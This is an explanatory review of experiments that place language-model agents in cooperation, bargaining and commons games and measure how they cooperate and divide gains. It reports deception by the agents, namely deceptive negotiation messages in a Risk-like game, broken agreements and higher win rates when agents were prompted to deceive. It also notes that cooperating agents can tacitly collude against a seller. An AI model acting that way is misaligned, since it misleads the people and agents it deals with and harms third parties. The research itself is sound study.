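# Cooperation and Fair Division Among Self-Interested Language-Model Agents

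## What kind of games are these, and what does "self-interested" mean for a language model?

Language-model agents are programs in which a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads a description of a situation and chooses what to do or say next. When several agents share a setting and each has its own goal, the result for each depends on what the others choose. Game theory, the mathematics of such decisions, describes the setting as a game consisting of players, the strategies open to each, a payoff (a number) for each player under every combination of strategies, and the information each player has. Researchers put language-model agents into such games to find out whether they cooperate, what they agree on when they can talk, and how they divide the gains.

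### How an experiment runs

An experimenter writes a prompt for each agent that gives the rules, the available actions, how the agent earns points and sometimes a secret objective. A program sends the prompt to the model, reads the chosen action from the reply, updates the game and sends a description of its new state to the next agent to move. When the game ends, it adds up the points.

In the smallest designs, each agent makes one decision. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models baseline games in which the players choose their actions simultaneously, without talking first, and the program looks up their points in a table.

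Other games are much more complex. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a board game inspired by *Risk*, in which four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret objective, to hold two diagonally opposite regions, and sees only the territories it owns or borders. On its turn, a player can attack, move troops, send troops to help an opponent, or open one private conversation of at most eight messages. Players may lie in these conversations, and the game does not enforce promises. The first player to complete its objective wins. The paper reports over 1,100 games with six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families, including 82 in which one human played against three models.

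A final score leaves out much of what happens in such a game, so *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests built on mixed-motive games, covers agents' reasoning and messages as well as their actions. O'Neill and colleagues similarly compared agents' private reasoning with the messages they sent. They found deceptive messages in 20.2% of negotiations for a mix of their six models, and in 31.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest. Those figures depend on a model's written reasoning being a fair record of why it acted, which is far from certain.

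### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems by how far the players' interests agree. In a fully cooperative system, all agents work towards one objective, as when manager, architect and developer agents write one piece of software. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess, so the two players cannot both gain from an agreement. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

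The survey defines a player's payoff in a mixed-motive game as α times its private payoff plus (1 − α) times a payoff shared by the team, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures self-interest. Most experiments with self-interested agents instead use a prompt that in effect sets α to 1, so the agent should consider only its own points. The common interest then comes from the game itself, because some outcomes are better for everybody than others.

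The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example. Two players each cooperate or defect. Tewolde and colleagues use the following payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Defecting earns a player 3 points instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is better either way (game theorists call it a dominant strategy), so two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 1 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Yet both would prefer the outcome in which they both cooperate and get 2 each. Moving to that outcome would be a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one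 player better off and nobody worse off. In a social dilemma like this one, each player gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if nobody cooperates.

A player's outside option is what it gets if the players reach no agreement, which is 1 here. The surplus is how much more the players get in total by cooperating than without an agreement, which is 4 − 2 = 2. A side payment is a transfer of payoff from one player to another that leaves the total unchanged. Mutual cooperation benefits both players without a side payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in the next game.

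### The Escape Room

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Escape Room, a game for programs that learn from rewards by trial and error. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later used it to test language models. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, and lose 1 point of reward, before the other can leave through a door and collect 10 points. The joint gain is 9 points, and without a transfer the agent at the door gets all the benefit.

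In the original rules an agent can also stay where it is for a payoff of 0, and it loses 1 if it moves in vain. One round then looks like this:

| | Other stays | Other goes to door | Other pulls lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| **Go to door** | −1, 0 | −1, −1 | 10, −1 |
| **Pull lever** | −1, 0 | −1, 10 | −1, −1 |

Pulling the lever always brings −1 and staying always brings 0, so a selfish agent never pulls. If nobody pulls, an agent that walks to the door loses a point. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both agents to stay put and get 0.

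Persuading one agent to pull would not by itself be a Pareto improvement, because the puller would go from 0 to −1. If the agent at the door makes a side payment of *t*, the puller ends with *t* − 1 and the other with 10 − *t*, so any *t* between 1 and 10 leaves both better off than staying. Hua and colleagues propose 5.5, which gives each agent 4.5. A payment of 1.5 would also benefit both, leaving the puller with 0.5 and the other with 8.5. The agents therefore have to agree both to cooperate and on one payment from a wide range, and which payment is fair is a separate question.

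Agents can solve the cooperation problem and still divide the gains unevenly. In the 2020 experiments, ordinary learners failed to cooperate and ended with a negative joint return, while learners that could reward each other came close to the maximum of 9. Yang and colleagues capped the reward for any one action at 2, which is enough to make pulling the lever worthwhile but far below the 5.5 needed for an equal split.

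There is a wrinkle in how Hua and colleagues present the game. Their text gives a total payoff of 0 when neither agent acts, while their payoff table gives −1 to each agent whenever both choose the same action. The likely explanation is that the table has only two actions, door and lever, and omits the option to stay. This has consequences for the theory. In the two-action table, an agent that expects the other to go to the door gets −1 whether it pulls the lever or not. Pulling then costs nothing extra, and one agent pulling for the other is already a Nash equilibrium, if only by a tie. The dilemma has its full force only when staying put is possible, and then the natural outside option is 0 each and the surplus is 9. (With −1 each the surplus would be 11. An even split comes to 4.5 each in both cases, because the two outside options are equal.)

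The agents' outside options can be unequal. Yang and colleagues also describe a version with fixed roles, in which one agent can only pull the lever and the other can only use the door, and the agent at the door loses points for every step it waits. That agent loses more if they fail to agree, so a shrewd lever-puller should be able to ask for more than half.

### Self-interest as an instruction

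A "selfish" player in these arguments is one that picks whatever brings it the most points. A language model's selfishness comes from a line in its prompt and from the program's scoring rule. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own total points, and Hua and colleagues define each agent as aiming to maximise its own reward. Game theory assumes that these points or rewards capture everything a player cares about, but nobody has shown that this is true of a language model.

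Some evidence suggests that telling a model to be selfish does not always make it act selfishly. When told to maximise its own points, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the one-shot games in *CoopEval*, where the newer models nearly always defected. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) gave six models a selfish prompt in a trading game. Two of them, LLaMA Maverick and LLaMA Scout, made far more trades that brought them no benefit, and the researchers call these two "overly pro-social".

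A model may make a bad trade out of generosity, but it may also have miscounted. Poor play seems a better explanation than generosity for cases that Tewolde and colleagues found, in which GPT-4o recognised the dominant action in its written reasoning but then chose at random in order to stay unpredictable.

Likewise, a model that defects after being told to maximise its own points has followed an instruction, so its defection is weak evidence of how it would behave without one. The wording of the prompt also affects behaviour. O'Neill and colleagues raised their agents' win rate from 22.2% to 30.9% by prompting them to negotiate more aggressively, and to 32.7% by prompting them to deceive when necessary. They suggest that models trained to be helpful assistants face some tension when a game requires them to compete, and that this makes them especially sensitive to prompts.

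People may want a selfish agent when it acts on their behalf. Wyse and colleagues give the example of a person who shares banking credentials with an agent and would not want it to give the money to charity at its own discretion, or to accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely. On this view, an agent that acts for somebody has to put that person's interests first, and it should cooperate with other agents when both sides benefit. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, agents that are each loyal to their own user can leave all the users worse off, so much of the research looks for rules under which a loyal agent has good reason to cooperate.

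### Who plays whom

In self-play, copies of one model play each other, and in cross-play, different models do. (Self-play is also the name of a training method, but here it refers only to a test.) Wyse and colleagues used only self-play and list this as a limitation. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of their six models three times, and O'Neill and colleagues had different models play in the same game.

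In self-play, two copies of one model are equally capable, so any difference in their payoffs must come from their positions or from chance. This makes self-play useful for studying the effect of a strong position. It is a weak guide to a market where agents from several companies meet, because two copies are likely to reason alike and so may agree unusually easily. Cross-play, in which different models play each other, is closer to that market, but a difference in payoffs can then come from the models, their positions or both.

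Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once per board and contract type, and rely on averages over 80 boards. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns more generally that negotiation results can depend on the model and the configuration of the surrounding framework, which makes studies hard to compare.

### What researchers measure

The cooperation rate is the share of choices in which an agent took the cooperative action. It can be measured only in games whose rules mark one action as cooperative, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The joint payoff is the sum of what all players get, and it can be calculated for any game with points. Researchers often rescale it to compare games. *CoopEval*, for example, sets the payoff when everybody defects to 0 and the payoff when everybody cooperates to 1.

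The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents win or cooperate. In *Cooperate to Compete*, the mixed group of models reached a deal in 94.0% of its negotiations and humans did in 83.5% (the paper's introduction gives 73.5%), yet humans won 41.5% of their games and the models won 22.0%. The models also kept only 70.2% of what they had agreed to.

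Unlike these numbers, the share of surplus shows who gained. It is a player's payoff above its outside option, divided by the surplus. The Gini coefficient is a general measure of inequality. For two players with payoffs r₁ and r₂, where r₂ is the larger, it equals (r₂ − r₁) / (2(r₁ + r₂)), which ranges from 0 when payoffs are equal to 0.5 when one player has everything.

Share of surplus and the Gini coefficient can give very different results, as the game of Wyse and colleagues shows. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares, give up a chip of the matching colour for each step and trade for the colours they lack. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and otherwise it gets nothing. On some boards, one agent can finish alone with 70 points, while the other cannot finish without help and would get 0. Together they can reach 140, so the surplus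 is 70.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Joint payoff | Gini | Shares of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | no surplus |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate | 2 and 2 | 4 | 0 | half each |
| Escape Room, payment of 5.5 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 9 | 0 | half each |
| Escape Room, payment of 2 | 1 and 8 | 9 | 0.39 | 1/9 and 8/9 |
| Trading game, equal payoffs | 70 and 70 | 140 | 0 | none and all |
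| Trading game, surplus split evenly | 105 and 35 | 140 | 0.25 | half each |

Mutual defection gets a perfect Gini score, so the coefficient means little unless it is reported with the joint payoff. On the uneven board, equal payoffs give the stronger agent no reason to help, since it could have earned its 70 points alone. The formula also fails when payoffs can be negative. If one agent in the Escape Room pulls the lever and gets no payment, the payoffs are −1 and 10 and the Gini is 0.61, above the maximum of 0.5 for two agents with nonnegative payoffs.

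## Do agents cooperate when they can neither talk nor make agreements?

Agents that cannot exchange messages know only what the others did in earlier rounds, so in a one-round game they know nothing about each other. In experiments under these conditions, some models cooperated in nearly every trial and others in almost none, even in games with identical rules.

### Forgiveness and turn-taking in older models

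*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two earlier OpenAI models, all now several generations old. The models played a wide range of two-player games for ten rounds each. They had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing before choosing.

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. One of GPT-4's opponents was a simple program that defects in the first round and cooperates in every later one. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected in the remaining nine, scoring 10 points in each. Its total of 90 was higher than the 72 it would have scored by returning to cooperation, but the two players' combined score was 100 instead of 154.

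GPT-4 may have been unforgiving or just playing well. Both players knew that there would be ten rounds. Selfish players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, since nobody can repay them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so constant defection is the equilibrium. GPT-4 probably did not reason this way, though, because it behaved no differently in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue.

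Akata and colleagues got the same behaviour when they relabelled the options, reordered them or changed the cover story. But when they told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started to cooperate again.

In the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different events, both get 0. Over several rounds, the fair solution is to take turns, which gives each an average of 8.5. Neither player can gain by breaking the pattern, because they would then be at different events and both get 0. People often settle into taking turns.

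GPT-4 chose its own favourite option every time, even against a program that alternated between the two options, so the players matched in only half of the rounds. Over ten rounds, that gives GPT-4 50 points and its partner 35, whereas taking turns would have given them 85 each.

When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards. When they asked it to predict before choosing its own move, it began to alternate too. When 195 people played against GPT-4, the same prompt led to more matching choices in the Battle of the Sexes and slightly more mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

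Some other models of that period were much more forgiving. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against programs that cooperated with a fixed probability. They repeated each game 100 times and quizzed the models on the rules and history, and the models mostly answered correctly. All three tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in similar experiments and seldom retaliated when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the opponent always cooperated.

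The models' instructions were to get as many points as possible in the long run, and a random opponent never responds to how it is treated. Under the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in the previous section, each cooperative move against such an opponent earns 1 point less than defecting. The apparent kindness of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 may therefore be partly a failure to detect that cooperating had no effect on the opponent.

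### Reasoning models often contribute less

Companies train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four non-reasoning models with their reasoning counterparts, running 100 trials for each game. They gave the models the rules but no goal, and told them that everything else, such as the best strategy or any future interaction, was uncertain.

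In Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. In their public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them into a pool, which the program doubles and divides equally. Each contribution gives every player 50 points, so the contributor loses 50. Everybody ends with 200 points if all contribute and 100 if nobody does.

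The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

| Model without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the gap varied widely. It was small for DeepSeek-V3, which rarely cooperated even without reasoning, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which nearly always cooperated even with it. The Claude pair is the cleanest comparison because it is one model with reasoning switched on or off, while o1 and GPT-4o may also differ in other parts of their training.

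Li and Shirado also used prompts to make GPT-4o reason. Its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first, and it fell by 57.7% when it had to reflect on its first answer and respond again. The request to respond again may have hinted that the first answer was wrong. In one of the step-by-step trials, the last step GPT-4o listed was to ensure its self-interest, although nobody had asked it to be selfish. Reasoning may therefore lower cooperation partly because a model that analyses a game with points but no stated goal assumes that its goal is to collect points.

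The models that cooperated little still gave points away. When they could give any part of 100 points to a partner who had none, o1 gave 42 on average and DeepSeek-R1 gave about 28, though a purely selfish player would give nothing. Giving in this game also reduces inequality, whereas cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma between equals does not.

Cooperation often depends on someone paying to punish those who don't contribute. o1 did this less often than GPT-4o. When one player took points from another, o1 paid to punish the taker in 59 of 100 trials and GPT-4o in 98. The DeepSeek and Claude pairs showed no consistent pattern across the punishment games.

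Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, made punishment part of a longer game, with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joins one of two groups and then contributes between 0 and 20 tokens to its group's pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally within the group. In one group, members can then spend further tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gives the receiver 1 token as a reward or takes away 3 as punishment. Each agent gets 52 tokens per round if all contribute everything, and 40 if nobody contributes. The program shuffles the agents' labels every round, so they cannot build individual reputations.

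| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or less | Joined the group with sanctions | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
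| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

The four models at the top are the ones without reasoning training, and none of them contributed 5 tokens or less. Piedrahita and colleagues asked these models to write down their reasons too, so writing out reasons is not enough by itself to cause free-riding. The o3-mini results also fit poorly with the paper's title, because o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. That comparison is weak, since o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview each had only one run, while the other models had five.

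o3-mini at high effort contributed the most of the reasoning models and earned the least, 3 tokens less per round than if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. A token spent on punishment destroys 4 tokens in total, and this group punished almost as often as it rewarded. A reward is only a side payment, because the receiver gains exactly what the giver spends. All the models used rewards more than punishments, while people in the experiment that inspired this design did the opposite and contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

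### Agents whose prompt recommended cooperation

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) is much more optimistic. It found that Gemini Pro agents (the paper cites the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro) "tend to cooperate" when they play several rounds and know that the game is not zero-sum.

In their network resource game, agents bid for shares of a limited capacity. An agent's share is its bid divided by the sum of all bids, and it pays what it bid. Suppose two agents each value the whole capacity at 2 points. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5, so each gets half the capacity, worth 1 point, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but keep 0.9. An agent whose opponent bids 0.1 could do even better by bidding about 0.35, which would leave it with about 1.21 and the opponent with 0.35. The game is therefore a social dilemma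 in which players choose from a range of actions instead of just two.

Yao and colleagues tried several prompts and got very different results. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round played the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total profit over all rounds recognised that the game was repeated, but they changed their actions very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

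In the resource game, the agents that reached the cooperative outcome had a prompt that explained why lower bids would benefit everybody and set the goal of establishing "a low-bid cooperation state". It told them to signal their intention with a low bid, match an opponent that bid low and punish one that exploited them. The experiment shows that Gemini can carry out a cooperative strategy without sending messages, but it is poor evidence that Gemini would choose one without these instructions. The result with the plainer multi-round prompt suggests that it might not.

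The other game, Cournot competition, is a standard model in which companies choose how much to produce and each extra unit lowers the price for everyone. In this version, two identical agents would each produce 5 units at the Nash equilibrium and earn 25 points. If both held back to 3.75 units, they would earn about 28 each, but either could then raise its output to 5.625 and earn about 32. In one run, both agents started at 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round and then to 3.75, the other followed, and both were at 3.75 by round 5. Yao and colleagues print the cooperative prompt only for the resource game and do not state which prompt the agents had in this run.

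They explain the behaviour by fairness. In their model, an agent acts as if it wanted to maximise

own payoff + θ × (estimated payoffs of the others) − (γ/2) × (sum of squared differences between its action and each of theirs).

The weight θ measures how much an agent cares about the others' payoffs, and γ measures how strongly it is pulled towards doing the same as everybody else. A selfish agent has θ = 0 and γ = 0, while an agent with θ = 1 cares about the others' payoffs as much as its own. The researchers work backwards from each action to the weights that would make it the best choice. When the first agent cut its output to 4 while the other stayed at 5, the first agent's θ was (15 − 2 × 4 − 5) / 5 = 0.4, where 15 is the value of a unit before the price effect. When both agents produce 3.75, θ is 1 for each.

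The agents' written reasoning gives this account some support. Agents didn't know what the others earned, so they assumed the others' payoffs worked like their own, which made equal actions look fair. When the researchers showed agents only the sum of everyone's actions, cooperation broke down and play became erratic, even though the sum is all an agent needs to calculate its own payoff. Cooperation also ended abruptly when one agent valued the good much more than the other.

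The weights describe an agent's actions but do not establish its motive. Each action gives one equation for two unknown weights, so the researchers have to assume one weight to calculate the other. Cooperation also faded as the game neared its end, and in the final round one agent played its selfish best response. An agent that valued fairness would have had no reason to stop cooperating near the end. The pattern fits a selfish player that cooperates while it expects something in return.

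Cooperation between the players can also harm someone outside the game. In the bidding example, the two agents together gain 0.8 points by lowering their bids from 0.5 to 0.1, and the seller loses the same amount. Economists call this tacit collusion when companies do it.

### Why the results disagree

The wording of the prompt explains part of the disagreement. Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the one in *CoopEval*, multiplied by 100. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's trials, where the prompt gave it no goal, but only about half the time in most of *CoopEval*'s one-shot games, which used a selfish prompt. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the goal may not account for the whole gap. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, GPT-4 cooperated in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma about friends sharing. Its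 stated reason was that a single choice was its only chance to show the values of the friendship, whereas having only one round is usually treated as a reason to defect.

Some models react to wording more than others. When Piedrahita and colleagues described their game as a community project, o1-mini's rate of free-riding fell from 69% to 46%, while Llama 3.3 contributed about 94% of its tokens with either description. The new description had only one run, however. Their ordinary prompt named no goal, but it was not entirely neutral, because the sample history in the paper includes the agent's rank, which could easily suggest a competition. Wording cannot fully explain the differences in cooperation between models, though, because Li and Shirado gave all eight models the same prompt and got cooperation rates from 0% to 100%.

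Repeating the game did little to make o1 cooperate. In theory it should help if players expect the game to go on for long enough, because they can reward cooperation later. Li and Shirado had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds without announcing how many there would be. All-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time throughout, as in the one-shot game. They earned 740 points on average, against 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o. These figures appear to be the whole group's gain over keeping all its points, which could be at most 4,000. If so, GPT-4o captured about 98% of the possible gain and o1 about 19%.

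DeepSeek-V3's results are more encouraging. It contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's one-shot trials but gave an average of 14.3 of 20 tokens over Piedrahita and colleagues' 15 rounds. The improvement may be due to repetition, the sanctions, or the option to contribute only some of the tokens.

Some evidence suggests that newer models cooperate less. Llama 3 cooperated less than Llama 2, for example, but Llama 3.3 was the most generous model in the public goods game with sanctions. The recent models in *CoopEval* nearly always defected, perhaps only because they are better at finding the selfish choice and following the instruction to take it. Weaker models can also fail to cooperate out of incompetence. Piedrahita and colleagues mention GovSim, a simulation in which smaller models often used up a shared resource despite good intentions.

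An agent's cooperation also depends on its partners, at least once a game is under way. Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o and o1 in the same groups, and over the rounds GPT-4o became less cooperative while o1 became more cooperative. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate started at 57.5% and ended below 50%. In any round of their game, a member that keeps its points ends up with exactly 100 more than a member that contributes, so o1, which kept its points more often, earned more than its GPT-4o partners. But the more o1 agents a group contained, the less the group earned in total.

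Yao and colleagues tested the response to an opponent more directly by controlling one of the two players in the Cournot game. When they raised that player's output to 5.625 in round 6, the Gemini agent raised its own from 3.75 to 5. When they then cut the player's output to 2.5, the agent immediately returned to 3.75. GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once, but that opponent had only resumed cooperating and had not made an extra concession like the cut to 2.5.

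### Strategies that compete in a population

A model can also write a complete strategy before play begins. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe in words strategies for aggressive, cooperative or neutral agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They then turned the descriptions into programs that competed in a simulated population. The population changed through a Moran process, in which members with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied and each copy replaces a random member.

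Whether cooperation spreads in such a population depends on how many players use each strategy, as well as on the strategies themselves. Suppose 12 players all meet each other for ten rounds, with the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma table in the previous section. Some always defect. The others play tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players get 20 points each from a match, and two defectors get 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, it gets 9 and the defector gets 12. If there are two tit-for-tat players, each totals 110 points and each defector 114, so selection favours defection. If there are three, the totals are 121 and 116, so selection favours cooperation. Players that always cooperate would do much worse, since they get nothing from a defector.

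Studies of newer models disagree about what such selection produces. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends the method to newer models from several providers and reports that their bias towards cooperation persists in populations of 12. It also cites a later study by Willis and colleagues in which newer models made outcomes worse for the whole population. That study used hundreds of agents and cultural evolution, in which behaviour spreads from agent to agent. A less successful strategy is more likely to take over by luck in a population of 12 than in one of hundreds. But the two studies differ in both population size and how strategies spread, so comparing them does not show whether either factor explains the disagreement.

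## When does negotiation lead to cooperation?

Some failures in games without communication look like misunderstandings that a short conversation could fix. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, GPT-4 chose its favourite event every time. The two players could have agreed to take turns if they had been able to talk. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. Such messages can help players find an agreement but can't give them a reason to keep it.

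### What talk can and cannot change

In the Battle of the Sexes, an agreement needs no enforcement, because both players get nothing if they go to different events. The game has more than one Nash equilibrium, but if the player who prefers football announces that it will go to the match, both players know which equilibrium to expect.

Talking can also help agents find trades that benefit both sides. Suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree about the rent and the moving date. The landlord gets 8 points for having its way on the rent and 2 for the date, and the tenant's points are the reverse. Meeting halfway on both issues gives them 5 points each. If each gives way on the issue it cares less about, they get 8 each. To find this trade, they have to learn what the other side values. This is risky because a player that knows the other's limits can bargain harder.

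In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate should have no effect on selfish players. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whether or not its partner believes the promise. The partner also learns nothing from the promise, because a player benefits from its partner's cooperation whatever it plans to do itself, so an honest player and a liar would both promise to cooperate.

### Paying first and hoping for repayment

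Many deals are also weak because one side has to do its part first. In the Escape Room, suppose the agent at the door promises to give the lever-puller 5.5 points afterwards. Once it has its 10 points, a selfish agent keeps them all, because giving any away would only lower its score. The other agent foresees this and doesn't pull. Giving the points in advance has a similar problem. Pulling the lever loses points, so the puller could take the 5.5 points and then not pull.

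When a supplier builds special machinery for one customer, the customer can then demand a lower price because the machinery is useless for anyone else. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In the trading game of Wyse and colleagues, an agent that hands over a chip now for a promised chip later takes the same kind of risk.

Repeated play can solve the problem if the players think another round is likely enough. Suppose the same two agents keep their roles in the Escape Room, another round follows with probability *p*, and the puller never pulls again after one missed payment. If the promised payment is *t*, an honest agent at the door expects a total of (10 − *t*) / (1 − *p*), while a cheat gets 10 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when *p* is at least *t*/10. An equal split, with a payment of 5.5, needs at least a 55% chance of another round, while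 a payment of 1.5 needs only 15%. The fairer deal is harder to sustain on trust alone because the agent at the door has more to gain by cheating.

### A shared fishery

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues tested the effect of discussion in a longer game called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The program then publishes all the catches and the agents discuss them freely. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

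The five agents can catch 50 tons of fish a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If one agent takes 11 tons and the others take 10, 49 tons remain and the lake holds 98 the next month. The group then has to catch 2 tons less than usual to let the lake refill. If everybody cuts back equally, the greedy agent loses only 0.4 tons after gaining 1. An agent that wants more fish therefore has an incentive to overfish, even though all five do better by holding back.

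Piatti and colleagues used two other scenarios with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. They ran each scenario five times per model. Agents that share the resource perfectly for 12 months get 120 units each.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average units per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
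| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

An average of 20 units means that the five agents together took all 100 units and nothing grew back. Four of the lowest-scoring models, including Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku, did this in the first month of every run. Since the discussion comes after the harvest, they had used up the resource before they could talk about it.

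To measure the effect of discussion, Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four best models in the table. Without discussion, agents overused the resource by 22% (the paper's introduction gives 21%). In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable level. The comparison covers only models that sometimes succeeded, so it doesn't show whether discussion would help a weaker model succeed if it survived the first month.

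Much of the difficulty seems to have been arithmetic. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and a model's score on this test closely predicted how long its groups survived. Adding a one-line warning to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount increased survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues describe this as "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the warning also gave the agents the sustainable limit, and part of the improvement may have come from no longer having to calculate it.

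The standard instructions encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. To test real self-interest, the researchers let four GPT-4o agents play for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average take fell from 66.0 units to 34.8. Talk did not reliably restrain the selfish agent, but in some runs the original four persuaded it to take less after a large first catch.

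Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiments and again found that large models could sustain the fishery while smaller ones failed without the extra line. They also tested DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4o. When they mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini came to behave more like DeepSeek-V3. The agents could see each other's catches as well as their messages, so GPT-4o-mini may have copied DeepSeek-V3's catches without being persuaded by its messages.

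### When there is not enough for everyone

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested newer models on a harsher version of the fishery, in which each agent needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and it leaves the game for good when they run out. The study ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, five times each in every setting.

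When the lake could hold 100 units, agents that could talk but not make rules got through 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs. In 72.5% of runs, at least one agent was still active after 12 rounds. Comparing the 52.5% with GPT-4o's almost identical survival rate in 2024 means little, because Rehm's condition for success is stricter and several of the eight models are small and cheap.

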